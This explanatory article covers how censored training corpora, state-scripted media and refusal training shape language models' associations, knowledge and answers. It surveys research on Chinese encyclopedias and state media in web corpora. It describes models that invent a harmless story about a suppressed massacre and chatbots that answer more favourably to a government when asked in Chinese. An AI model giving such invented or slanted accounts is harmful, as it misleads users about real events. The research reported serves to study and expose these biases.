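# Censored Training Data and Refusal Training as Ways of Shaping a Language Model's Values

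## Where a language model's knowledge, associations and values come from

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a body of text called the training corpus, and shorter rounds of training then turn it into an assistant. Governments and developers can shape how the model treats a subject at either stage, by keeping text out of the corpus or by later training the model to refuse requests about that subject.

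In an imaginary port called Dorvik, soldiers fire on striking dockworkers in June 1987, killing forty people, and the government bans all mention of it. Decades later, someone asks two language models, neither connected to a search engine, what happened in Dorvik that month. The first was trained on a corpus with no accounts of the shooting, because censors had deleted them all. The second was trained on a corpus with dozens of newspaper reports about it, but its developer then trained it to decline questions about the event. The first model might reply that it has no record of anything unusual, or make up something harmless, such as a regatta, while the second replies that it cannot discuss the matter.

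A model trained on censored data has missing knowledge, which is information it never learned, while a model trained to refuse has withheld knowledge, which is information it learned but does not state when asked. Both might sometimes reply "I'm unable to help with that", and the person asking could not tell them apart.

### Pretraining

Developers build models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, sets out in order. After collecting and cleaning the corpus comes pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The developer cuts the corpus into tokens (words or fragments of words), and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability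 that the model gave to the true token, averaged over the corpus:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour; T is the number of tokens in the corpus, and xₜ is the token at position t. If the model gave the true token a probability of 0.02, the loss at that position is 3.9; at a probability of 0.5, it is 0.7. After each batch of text, training adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. The formula has no term for truth or decency, and the model picks up facts and attitudes because they help it predict the next token.

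The training loss is a sum over tokens in the corpus, so a model learns nothing from text that isn't there. A report that soldiers shot forty dockworkers in Dorvik adds a few terms to the sum, and each term moves the parameters towards predicting those words. Deleting the report removes that effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) apply the same principle to individual tokens. They leave a document in place but cancel the loss on chosen tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The model still processes those tokens as context for later words and may learn from them that way, so a stricter variant also replaces them with a blank placeholder. Leaving a whole document out of the corpus removes its tokens both as prediction targets and as context.

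Leaving a subject out of the training data still slightly affects what the model learns about it, though. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so when a text continues with one token, training raises the model's score for that token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it. If the corpus mentions Dorvik in June 1987 only to describe a regatta, each mention makes "regatta" a little more likely and "massacre" a little less likely. The deleted reports would have had the opposite effect. Even without the direct accounts, funeral notices or a memoir that the censor missed may contain enough information for the model to infer what happened.

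### Post-training and refusal training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because both patterns occur in the training data. Post-training is the later, shorter training that turns the base model into an assistant and sets how it responds. Refusal training is post-training on examples or rewards that teach a model to decline certain requests.

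Developers usually begin with example pairs. Each pair joins a request to the reply they want: a short refusal where the request touches the restricted subject, a helpful answer where it does not. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) writes the objective as the pretraining loss over again, now computed on replies:

L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ) ]

In this formula, x is the request, y is the reply, π is the model's probabilities, and E is the average over a mixture of ordinary and restricted examples. The mixture includes ordinary examples because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a version with an explicit weight that sets the balance between the two kinds of example. Putting more weight on refusals makes the model more cautious but risks making it less useful.

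Some developers also train the model on pairs of replies to the same request, with one reply ranked above the other. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model writes three answers to each harmful prompt. If these include both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the "chosen" reply and the unsafe answer the "rejected" one. Training then makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one.

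Then come rewards. The model writes a reply, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A common form of the objective, to be maximised this time, is

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score for reply y to request x. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, π₀, and β sets how heavily that drift counts against it. As *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains, the scores can come from a separate model that has learned from human rankings of replies, or from a fixed rule that checks the output. For refusal training, the grader gives high marks for declining a restricted request and for answering a harmless one.

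None of these steps needs an account of what happened in Dorvik. The training text can consist of questions about the shooting and polite refusals to answer them, and neither formula has a term that penalises the model for retaining the newspaper reports.

Post-training also uses far less text than pretraining. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give figures for two openly documented models. SmolLM3 was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion during it, a ratio of about 300 to 1. The smaller Olmo 3 model, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on roughly 6.1 trillion and 45 billion, a ratio of 135 to 1. Refusals make up only a small part of the post-training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list 2.27 million examples for the first round of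 post-training of their small reasoning model. About 90,000 of them, or 4%, are labelled as safety examples, and some of those may not be refusals. Over 70% teach mathematics, science and programming.

Disproportions like these underlie the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the claim that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use with people. Vergara-Browne and colleagues consider this claim too vague to test, so they restate it as the claim that many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program require only a short one if the program can call on a pretrained model. Critics of the hypothesis reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much further training, which would be odd if the model already had the ability. Comparing token counts cannot settle the disagreement, because a small amount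 of text can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

Refusal training is only one kind of post-training. If developers replace the refusal in each example pair with an officially approved account of Dorvik, the same procedure produces a model that gives steered answers, meaning it presents the subject in an approved framing instead of refusing to discuss it. Another kind, unlearning, aims to erase knowledge that a model already has. A chatbot that never refuses may therefore have had a lot of post-training on the subject.

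### Association, knowledge, propensity and value

People who ask what censorship does to a model's "views" tend to run together four things that can vary separately.

| Term | Meaning | In the Dorvik case |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A learned statistical link between a concept and other words | "Dockworkers" makes "rioters" more probable than "victims" |
| Factual knowledge | Information the model has learned, whether or not it states it | Forty people died |
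| Propensity | What a model tends to do, as opposed to what it knows or is able to do | It declines questions about the shooting |
| Value | A stable tendency to judge or choose one way across many different prompts | It condemns soldiers who fire on unarmed strikers, whatever country or year the prompt names |

A single model could fit all four rows. It could associate dockworkers with rioting, store the death toll, refuse to state it, and still condemn such shootings when the prompt doesn't mention Dorvik. A developer who removed the refusal would change the third row but might not change the others. Testing only the third row would reveal almost nothing about the fourth.

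Knowledge and propensity also need to be measured differently. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that more of a capability only helps with a task, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. They therefore model success as most likely when a propensity falls within a certain range. Readiness to decline requests fits that pattern, since a model that declines everything and a model that declines nothing are both poor assistants. They count value alignment among the propensities, and on the definitions above, a value is a propensity that concerns judgement or choice and holds across many prompts.

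The word "stable" is the weak point in that definition. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) observes that a model's preferences are not guaranteed to stay the same across tasks, such as writing a news article and writing a video script. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats a model's value as a spread of possible answers rather than a single position. On its account, the parameters supply a latent core, but what the model expresses on a given occasion also depends on the context and the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent values, if any, today's leading systems have, so alignment research in practice studies behaviour. Calling a stable pattern of judgement a "value" is therefore a convention for describing behaviour and does not imply that the model cares about dockworkers.

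### Who censors the text, and how

Data-level censorship is the removal or suppression of text before a model learns from it, by either a state or a developer. A state restricts what people may publish, usually with human readers in mind, and this affects models later, when developers collect training text from what remains on the public web. A developer can remove chosen documents or words from the corpus itself, which is called data filtering. The filter can be as simple as a list of banned terms, or it can use a second model to read and score each suspect document.

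A state or a developer can also shape a corpus by adding large amounts of text it favours, which is called flooding. The state can publish this text in newspapers and on websites it controls, and the developer can mix in documents written for the purpose.

Removing passages from a corpus and flooding it with opposing ones can leave a model with the same association but different knowledge. Suppose 40 of 100 passages about Dorvik call the event a massacre and 60 call it a riot. A model that minimises its loss will give "massacre" a probability of about 0.4. If censors delete 30 of the massacre passages, the share falls to 10 in 70, or one in seven. If propagandists instead add 180 riot passages, it falls to 40 in 280, which is also one in seven. But after the flooding, all 40 massacre accounts remain in the corpus, with their names and death toll, and the model can still learn from them. Real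 models generalise across wordings and do not match frequencies this exactly, but the difference between outnumbering a fact and deleting it does not depend on the exact numbers.

A topic can be missing from a corpus without anyone having censored it. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 38.7 billion after routine cleaning, which discarded pages that were too short, too repetitive or not in English. This cleaning could remove all mention of an event that only the local press covered, in the local language. They also made an openly political cut to their post-training text. Much of that text was reasoning written by other models, including two from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, and they discarded examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". Developers therefore filter post-training data as well as pretraining data, and they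 sometimes filter for values as well as hazards.

Researchers have tested developers' filtering on toxic language and hazardous science, while the evidence on state censorship concerns politics, so findings on one subject may not apply to another. Someone who removes papers on making viruses more dangerous wants the model to lack certain facts. A government that deletes accounts of a shooting may want that too, but it also cares how people judge the army. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect that filtering works differently for these two aims. Precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can find, whereas propensities such as toxicity don't require precise knowledge.

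Censored training data and refusal training can be compared on three points. The first is whether the restriction changes the model's associations, knowledge and values, or only its readiness to answer. The second is how visible the restriction is to an outsider, who can recognize it from a refusal but not from a confident story about a regatta. The third is how hard the change is to undo. Further training may be enough to stop the refusing model from declining, but correcting the uninformed model would require finding the missing reports and training it on them.

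## How censored text changes the associations a model learns

The Chinese government blocks Chinese-language Wikipedia, whose volunteers write without state censorship. It allows Baidu Baike, a much larger online encyclopedia whose operator censors entries before they appear. Developers have trained language software on both. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, the first direct study of how censored training text affects such software, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared the associations that the same training method produces from each encyclopedia.

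### A censored encyclopedia and a blocked one

Baidu, which runs China's dominant search engine, lets registered users write the entries in Baidu Baike but restricts what they can publish. Citizen Lab's *Who's the Boss?* (2013) explains that Chinese websites have to make sure their users' posts comply with the law, however vague it is. Margaret Roberts described the resulting restrictions in a talk on the study, *Margaret Roberts & Jeffrey Ding on Censorship's Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, from the Center for the Governance of AI. A user who tries to create an entry on the June 4th movement, the 1989 protests around Tiananmen Square, gets an automatic notice that it isn't possible. Entries on political subjects have to follow official news sources. Blocking entries removes text, while requiring official sources shapes the text that remains, so the two rules could affect a model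 differently.

Comparing encyclopedias reveals some of the gaps. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, matched thousands of entries across Wikipedia and Baidu's encyclopedia. Wikipedia's article on the artist and government critic Ai Weiwei had more than 20,000 characters and Baidu's had 2,000, even though Baidu's articles in the sample were longer on average (12,679 characters, compared with 8,174 for Wikipedia's).

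Blocking also reduced the amount of uncensored text. Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that Chinese Wikipedia contributors outside the block cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, although they could edit as freely as before. Zhang and Zhu attribute the drop to social effects, arguing that people get more out of contributing when the group is large and that the block had made it smaller. By the time of Roberts's talk, Baidu Baike had 16 times as many pages as Chinese Wikipedia. A developer who simply wanted the most Chinese text would therefore have had a reason to choose the censored source.

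### Turning associations into numbers

The study used word embeddings, an older way of representing language. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. For example, "lecture" and "talk" have similar vectors because writers use them in much the same sentences.

Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are by the angle between them:

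cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. Two vectors pointing in the same direction have a similarity of 1, two at right angles have 0, and two pointing in opposite directions have −1.

Yang and Roberts used embeddings that another research team had already trained on the two encyclopedias, with the same method for both. They collected about 100 target words in each of several categories, such as freedom, democracy, election, surveillance and the Communist Party. For democracy, for example, they took the words closest to "democracy" in both embeddings. They then measured every target word against positive and negative words, using one list from the vocabulary of Chinese propaganda and another of general evaluative adjectives.

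The association score of a target word w is its average similarity to the positive words, A, minus its average similarity to the negative words, B:

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) over a in A − mean cos(w, b) over b in B

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Similarity of "democracy" to | Wikipedia | Baidu Baike |
|---|---|---|
| stability | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| progress | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| chaos | 0.20 | 0.35 |
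| turmoil | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Association score | 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |

The effect size for a whole category is the average score in Baidu Baike minus the average score in Wikipedia, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. Suppose the category has one other word, "ballot", which scores 0.00 in Wikipedia and 0.10 in Baidu Baike. The average is then 0.10 in Wikipedia and 0.00 in Baidu Baike, the standard deviation is about 0.13, and the effect size is −0.10/0.13, or about −0.8. The minus sign means that the category's associations are more negative in Baidu Baike than in Wikipedia, although "ballot" on its own scores higher in Baidu Baike. The associations in Baidu Baike need not be negative in absolute terms.

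Yang and Roberts also ran a permutation test, reshuffling the vectors between the groups many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the real one.

### What the encyclopedias taught

On the propaganda vocabulary, the effect size was −0.62 for freedom, −0.50 for democracy, −0.66 for collective action (protests and similar activity) and +1.05 for the Communist Party. All four differences are in the direction one would expect from Chinese government messaging.

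These words are not banned in China. Jeffrey Ding, a researcher on Chinese AI who responded to Roberts at the Center for the Governance of AI, noted that the Party had adopted the word "democracy" and put it second on a list of 12 core values in 2013. He wondered whether the word might carry approved connotations. Roberts replied that the category covers about a hundred related terms, so one word could differ from the rest. Either way, Baidu Baike has plenty of text about democracy, and the embedding learned its associations from that text.

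Propaganda vocabulary is also a fairly easy test to pass, because if editors have to follow official news sources, official phrases will appear near the subjects that officials use them for. General adjectives are a better check on whether the lean extends beyond stock phrases. Roberts described the overall pattern as similar on both lists, but the results for people whom the authorities condemn had opposite signs. The effect size was −0.91 on one list, which fits the prediction that Baidu Baike would present these people worse than Wikipedia does, and +0.50 on the other, where Baidu Baike appeared to present them better.

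Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to form strong links with either positive or negative words. Ding had earlier asked why censors' erasure of people and events should lead to a hostile portrayal of them, when a neutral one seemed likelier. Roberts agreed that the results for such people and events were less decisive and said missing entries were the likely reason.

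Their explanation fits how embeddings are trained. A word's vector starts out roughly random, and training adjusts it each time the word occurs in the corpus. If the word occurs only a few times, its vector depends heavily on which sentences the censors left in. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, found that the vectors of rare words are more scattered, and suggest the reason is that these words occur in a narrower and noisier set of contexts. A rare word's vector can easily be nearer the positive words on one list but nearer the negative words on another. If censors removed every mention of a name, it would have no vector to test.

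The category also mixes members of the Gang of Four, the officials whom the Party blames for the worst of the Cultural Revolution, with dissidents whom censors have tried to erase. Official histories denounce the Gang of Four at length, and an embedding can learn hostility from those denunciations, but erasure leaves no comparable text about the dissidents. In the Dorvik example, a strike leader whom newspapers call a traitor 3,000 times will acquire a strongly negative association, while one whose name survives in only three sentences will have a weak association that could lean either way.

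Weak associations may also make censorship harder. Roberts suggested that a content filter built on Baidu Baike could be worse at recognizing banned subjects, because the text it learned from contains so little about them. She and Yang had not tested this.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

Yang and Roberts next asked whether these differences carry over into software built on the embeddings. They trained three types of machine learning model to classify news headlines as positive or negative. They made two versions of each type, which used the same training headlines and human labels and differed only in whether their embeddings came from Baidu Baike or Wikipedia.

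For the most accurate type, the two versions scored 82.84% and 81.60%, so a developer comparing only accuracy would have little reason to look further. But the Baidu Baike versions tended to rate headlines about freedom, democracy, elections and collective action more negatively. In one headline, Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Wikipedia version labelled it positive and the Baidu Baike version labelled it negative. Sometimes the Wikipedia version was wrong instead. It labelled a headline about democratization in Bhutan positive, while the Baidu Baike version agreed with the human label.

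An accuracy score counts errors without recording their direction. Suppose two classifiers label the same 1,000 headlines, 20 of them about democracy, and each makes 180 errors, including 8 on the democracy headlines. One marks 8 favourable democracy headlines as negative, and the other marks 8 unfavourable ones as positive. Both are 82% accurate overall and get 12 of the 20 democracy headlines right, so neither score distinguishes them.

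Yang and Roberts measured the lean by subtracting the human label from the classifier's prediction, with negative labels coded as −1 and positive ones as +1. In the invented test, each of the first classifier's democracy errors counts as −2 and each of the second's as +2, giving averages of −0.8 and +0.8 over the 20 headlines. Comparing these averages category by category reveals a political lean that the accuracy score doesn't show, but a developer would only think to do this after suspecting a lean on a particular subject.

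### Whether censorship caused the difference

The study shows that the two encyclopedias teach different associations, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from censorship. Graeme Hirst, a computational linguist at the University of Toronto, argued in a Wired article by Will Knight, which Brandknew reprinted as *How Censorship Can Influence Artificial Intelligence*, that it is hard to attribute the result to censorship without a careful study of how the encyclopedias differ. He also said that Chinese Wikipedia might itself contain anti-Chinese or openly pro-democracy material. The effect size can't resolve this, because it measures only the gap between the two sources. It would be negative if Wikipedia treated democracy unusually favourably or if Baidu Baike treated it with unusual hostility.

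Roberts conceded that some of the difference may come not from censorship but from self-censorship or cultural differences between the people who write the entries. Self-censorship is still partly a product of government policy, and it keeps text out of a corpus just as a censor's deletions do. Cultural difference is a rival explanation. Citizen Lab had noted that Chinese Wikipedia has a Taiwanese slant because of who uses it, and that the government, the company or the users can be responsible for a short or missing entry in Baidu Baike.

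Yang and Roberts tried to test the cultural explanation with an online survey of about 1,000 people in mainland China. Roberts presented the survey in her talk, but it is not in the published paper. For each target word, respondents saw the closest descriptive word from each embedding and chose the one that fitted better. Neither encyclopedia's embedding matched their choices better overall. This counts against the idea that Baidu Baike simply records how mainland Chinese people think. It doesn't rule out a difference between the two groups of editors, who may not resemble the public. Some respondents may also have answered political questions cautiously.

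Hirst was also unsure how the researchers had measured the sentiment of headlines, and whether that step had introduced bias. The design partly addresses this concern. Both versions of each classifier learned from the same labels, so biased labelling alone would not explain why their errors skew in different directions.

The association score is also flawed. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proved that tests of this kind can find an association where the corpus has none if the positive and negative words differ in frequency. This happens because a vector's length depends on how common its word is, and cosine similarity divides by length. The results can also depend heavily on which words are chosen. In the paper's tests, "door" came out as more male than "curtain" when measured against "masculine" and "feminine", but more female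 when measured against "man" and "woman". Those tests used single words. The long lists in the encyclopedia study are less likely to skew the result by accident, but longer lists do not remove the frequency problem.

Valentini and colleagues measured how much a word's frequency can distort its apparent associations. They randomly removed sentences containing "he" from English Wikipedia, cutting the word from about 12 million occurrences to as few as 10,000 without changing the kinds of sentences it appeared in. Under one embedding method, "war" and "battle" then looked more female than "hostess". Comparing the same words in two encyclopedias would cancel such distortions only if the words had similar relative frequencies in both. Censorship and official style probably change those frequencies, so some of the measured gap between the encyclopedias may reflect how often Baidu Baike uses words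 like "stability" rather than the words it associates them with.

Experiments that delete text from a single corpus avoid the problem of different authors. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) trained word embeddings on 20 years of *New York Times* articles. In these embeddings, science words were closer to male terms and arts words to female ones. They estimated how much each article contributed to that pattern, removed the 10,000 that contributed most (less than 1% of the corpus), and retrained the embeddings. In one widely used type of embedding, the effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11. The new embeddings did about as well as the old ones on a standard test of word analogies, so here too a general measure of quality did not reveal the change.

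When Brunet and colleagues deleted articles from two corpora and ran two association tests, 38 of 40 targeted deletions changed the association score significantly, compared with only 2 of 36 random deletions. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. A censor who removes a small, well-chosen set of documents could therefore change associations for words that the documents never mention. But Brunet and colleagues chose articles by calculating their effect on the score, while a political censor chooses them by content. The experiment therefore shows that deletion can have large effects, but not how large they were in China.

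Ding proposed a cleaner political test that would train one model on all the posts from the social network Weibo over some period and another on only the posts that survived censorship. Both sets would come from the same users and period, so deletion would be the only difference. Roberts liked the idea but noted that researchers trying to reconstruct what censorship removed can't recover what people never dared to post.

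On present evidence, censorship is a likely cause of part of the gap between the encyclopedias. Nobody has measured how large a part.

### What carries over to current models

The study's embeddings give each word the same vector in every sentence. Current language models compute a new representation each time a word appears, so they represent "democracy" differently in a sentence about ancient Athens than in one about Hong Kong. They also learn much more than word similarity, and an effect size of −0.50 in an embedding does not predict how a chatbot will answer.

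Language models still learn from which words occur together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how models internally link pairs such as France and Paris. In two models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, a simple and consistent link tended to form once the paired terms had appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times on average. A smaller model needed around 4,000. The timing of these appearances during pretraining made no difference. If the same holds for censored subjects, censorship that pushes a pair of terms below the threshold could leave a model with a much less orderly link, even if some mentions survive. But the study examined only factual relations and left other associations, such as the one between pilots and men, for later work.

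Researchers have adapted association tests to chatbots by asking the model to pair words with groups. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) gave GPT-4 this kind of test in five languages and found that bias scores varied with the language of the prompt. But *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) describes such a test as an indirect measure and questions whether it reaches automatic associations, since it asks for a deliberate response. A chatbot's pairings also reflect its post-training, whereas a researcher can read an embedding's associations directly from its vectors.

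Current models learn from many sources, including state media, and this is the larger obstacle to extrapolating from the encyclopedias. Chinese rules require the training data of generative AI services to come from "lawful sources", which Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) interprets as excluding censored content. Yet when *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two standard questionnaires on morals and values to ten Chinese and ten American models, all twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Prompting in Chinese reduced this tendency only slightly. The questionnaires cover broad values, so a model could give typically American answers and still have learned Baidu Baike's associations for "democracy" or "collective action".

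## How state-controlled media reaches the answers of commercial chatbots

Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish their training text, so outsiders can't check directly whether a chatbot has learned a government's preferred associations. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), including both researchers who compared the Chinese encyclopedias, investigated this indirectly through six studies. They looked for state-written text in a public corpus, tested whether commercial models could recite it, added it to a small model's training data, and compared how chatbots answer the same political questions in different languages. They consider none of the studies decisive, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results as a whole.

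### State-written text in a public corpus

The researchers looked for state-written text on the web using two sets of examples. The first was 530,694 articles that Chinese newspapers, some of them commercial, had apparently printed on instructions from the central government between 2012 and 2022. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and carries officially approved news. They call both sets "state-coordinated media".

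They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public corpus with about 189 million Chinese documents. CulturaX draws on Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages and a common source of training text. The researchers again used cosine similarity, but each vector now recorded a document's five-word sequences. Documents by different writers share few such sequences, so the researchers counted a similarity of 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked the weakest matches, which scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 85.6% of these pairs and the other in 94.8%.

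About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. Documents that mentioned soccer or the weather matched at about the same rate. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. These figures are probably too low, because the two collections contain only some of what the Chinese state writes or dictates. Waight and colleagues list this imperfect measurement as one of their study's two main limits.

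Only 12% of the matching documents came from a government or news website that the researchers could identify. The ten websites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site, and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages shared only some passages with the state text. A developer who blocked official Chinese websites would therefore miss most of the matching documents.

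Counting by website gives a much smaller figure. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media outlets supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in another public corpus. The two figures come from different corpora and use different definitions of state media, but one would expect a gap in this direction if official phrasing spreads mostly through websites that state media don't run.

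Waight and colleagues also report that the matching documents outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares wording copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single website. When they searched for the wording of Wikipedia articles in the same way, 0.13% of the corpus matched, and the ratio fell to about 12 to 1. The lower figure is the fairer comparison, but their summary for general readers, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, gives only the higher one.

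### Phrases that commercial models can recite

A public corpus is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic used. Models memorize a small part of their training text, especially passages that recur often, so the researchers tested for memorization to get more direct evidence. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases highly distinctive of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and compared the continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if turning the continuation into the real ending took fewer single-character edits than 40% of the length of the longer of the two.

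The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, rates at least as high as those for ordinary web phrases. A stricter limit of 20% roughly halved the rates. The endings of the state phrases were, if anything, harder to guess without having seen them, even though many of the phrases string together party slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". The researchers counted the different endings that followed each opening in a sample of web text, and only about 6% of the state openings always led to the same ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones.

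The models' training data therefore very probably included state phrasing. But the recited slogans don't show how much of this text the data included, or whether it affected the models' answers to political questions.

The researchers have since repeated the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on their project website, reports higher rates than before, but changes in method may explain part of the increase. The researchers explicitly told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed replies up to four times as long, and scored the best match anywhere in the reply. These changes applied to both state and ordinary phrases, so comparing the two kinds of phrase is more reliable than comparing old and new models.

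### Adding scripted news to a small model

Ideally, researchers would train two large models from scratch, one with state media in its corpus and one without. Because this was too expensive, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model with very little Chinese in its training corpus, on Chinese documents. They did this three times, each time starting from the same model and adding a different set of up to 64,000 documents. The table summarizes each version's answer to one test question, translated from Chinese.

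| Documents added | How the researchers chose them | "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles that the government had scripted | No, its socialist system is a form of democracy |
| Non-scripted news | Other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
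| General web text | Random Chinese documents from CulturaX of similar length, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media | Yes, it is a unitary state led by the Communist Party |

Every version then went through the same short post-training, almost entirely in English, so that it could answer questions. Each version answered 144 Chinese-language questions about China. GPT-4o compared these answers with those of the version that had no added documents and chose the one more favourable to China. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, a version's answer was chosen almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

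A model can score 80% even if only 60% of its answers became more favourable. If the other 40% are equally favourable and the judge picks at random when answers are equal, the model also gets credit for half of those. The score measures how often answers became more favourable but not by how much. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate answers one at a time, and the scripted news again raised favourability most.

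All three sets of documents made the model more favourable to China, so some of the effect comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind. The comparison between the two sets of news articles is more informative, because both came from state-controlled newspapers and covered similar topics. The topics were matched only roughly, in categories as broad as "business and finance", but the comparison suggests that the government's scripts have an effect beyond that of ordinary Chinese news.

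Individual answers don't always follow the overall order. When the researchers asked whether Chinese local elections were fair, the version trained with general web text answered that they were and that China had a multi-party system. The version trained with non-scripted news gave the most critical answer, pointing out that candidates need the government's approval.

Of the six studies, only this one changed a model's training text and measured the result, so only it shows directly that state-scripted text causes more favourable answers. The finding held when the researchers repeated the experiment on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The size of the effect in a commercial model is less clear. The Llama models were trained on the scripted news at the end of pretraining, and recent training text tends to influence a model more. A commercial developer would normally mix such text into a far larger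 corpus. The scripted news also had a weaker effect when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. They present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, not as a simulation of commercial training.

The effect was strongest when the question was in simplified Chinese, the language of the added articles. It carried over most to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and less to English. If commercial models had learned from the same kind of text, they too should be more favourable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese.

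### The same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues tested that prediction by putting political questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which had come from the Chinese prompt. On questions about China, the assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from chance.

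The results for individual questions suggest that the average was near 50% because differences in opposite directions cancelled out. Most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt on some questions about other countries and the answer to the English prompt on others. A larger test of four models, with GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges, found a similar pattern. Prompting in Chinese produced no clear preference on Britain or the United States, but it made several models more favourable to Russia and North Korea, which China's state media might be expected to portray positively.

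In that larger test, bigger models showed a wider gap on China. Claude Opus was more favourable in Chinese 88.2% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the smaller Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o was more favourable in Chinese 84.0% of the time, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3.5.

The researchers had written these questions themselves, and some were blunt, such as whether a named leader is a dictator. Their fifth study therefore used 822 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions people had posted on two Chinese question-and-answer websites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every model tested was again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers estimate, however, that Chinese politics came up in the first prompt of only 1.7% of the Chinese-language WildChat conversations. Nearly half of the political prompts they examined asked for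 essays or other writing, which can pass a slant on to more readers.

These two studies changed only the language of the question, so they show that language affects the answer, but not what in the training process causes the effect. People who write in Chinese may be warmer towards China than people who write in English, whether or not the state influences them. Developers may also do more post-training in English than in Chinese. The Llama experiment makes state media a credible cause, but nobody has tested how much of the difference between languages it explains in commercial models.

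The gap persists in newer models. For *Model Audit*, another page on their website, the researchers tested nine models that were recent when the paper appeared in May 2026, and all nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The new percentages aren't strictly comparable with the old ones because the original tests included refusals, which usually lost when compared with a real answer. The new tests left out any question that a model refused to answer in either language, which excluded 23.8% of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

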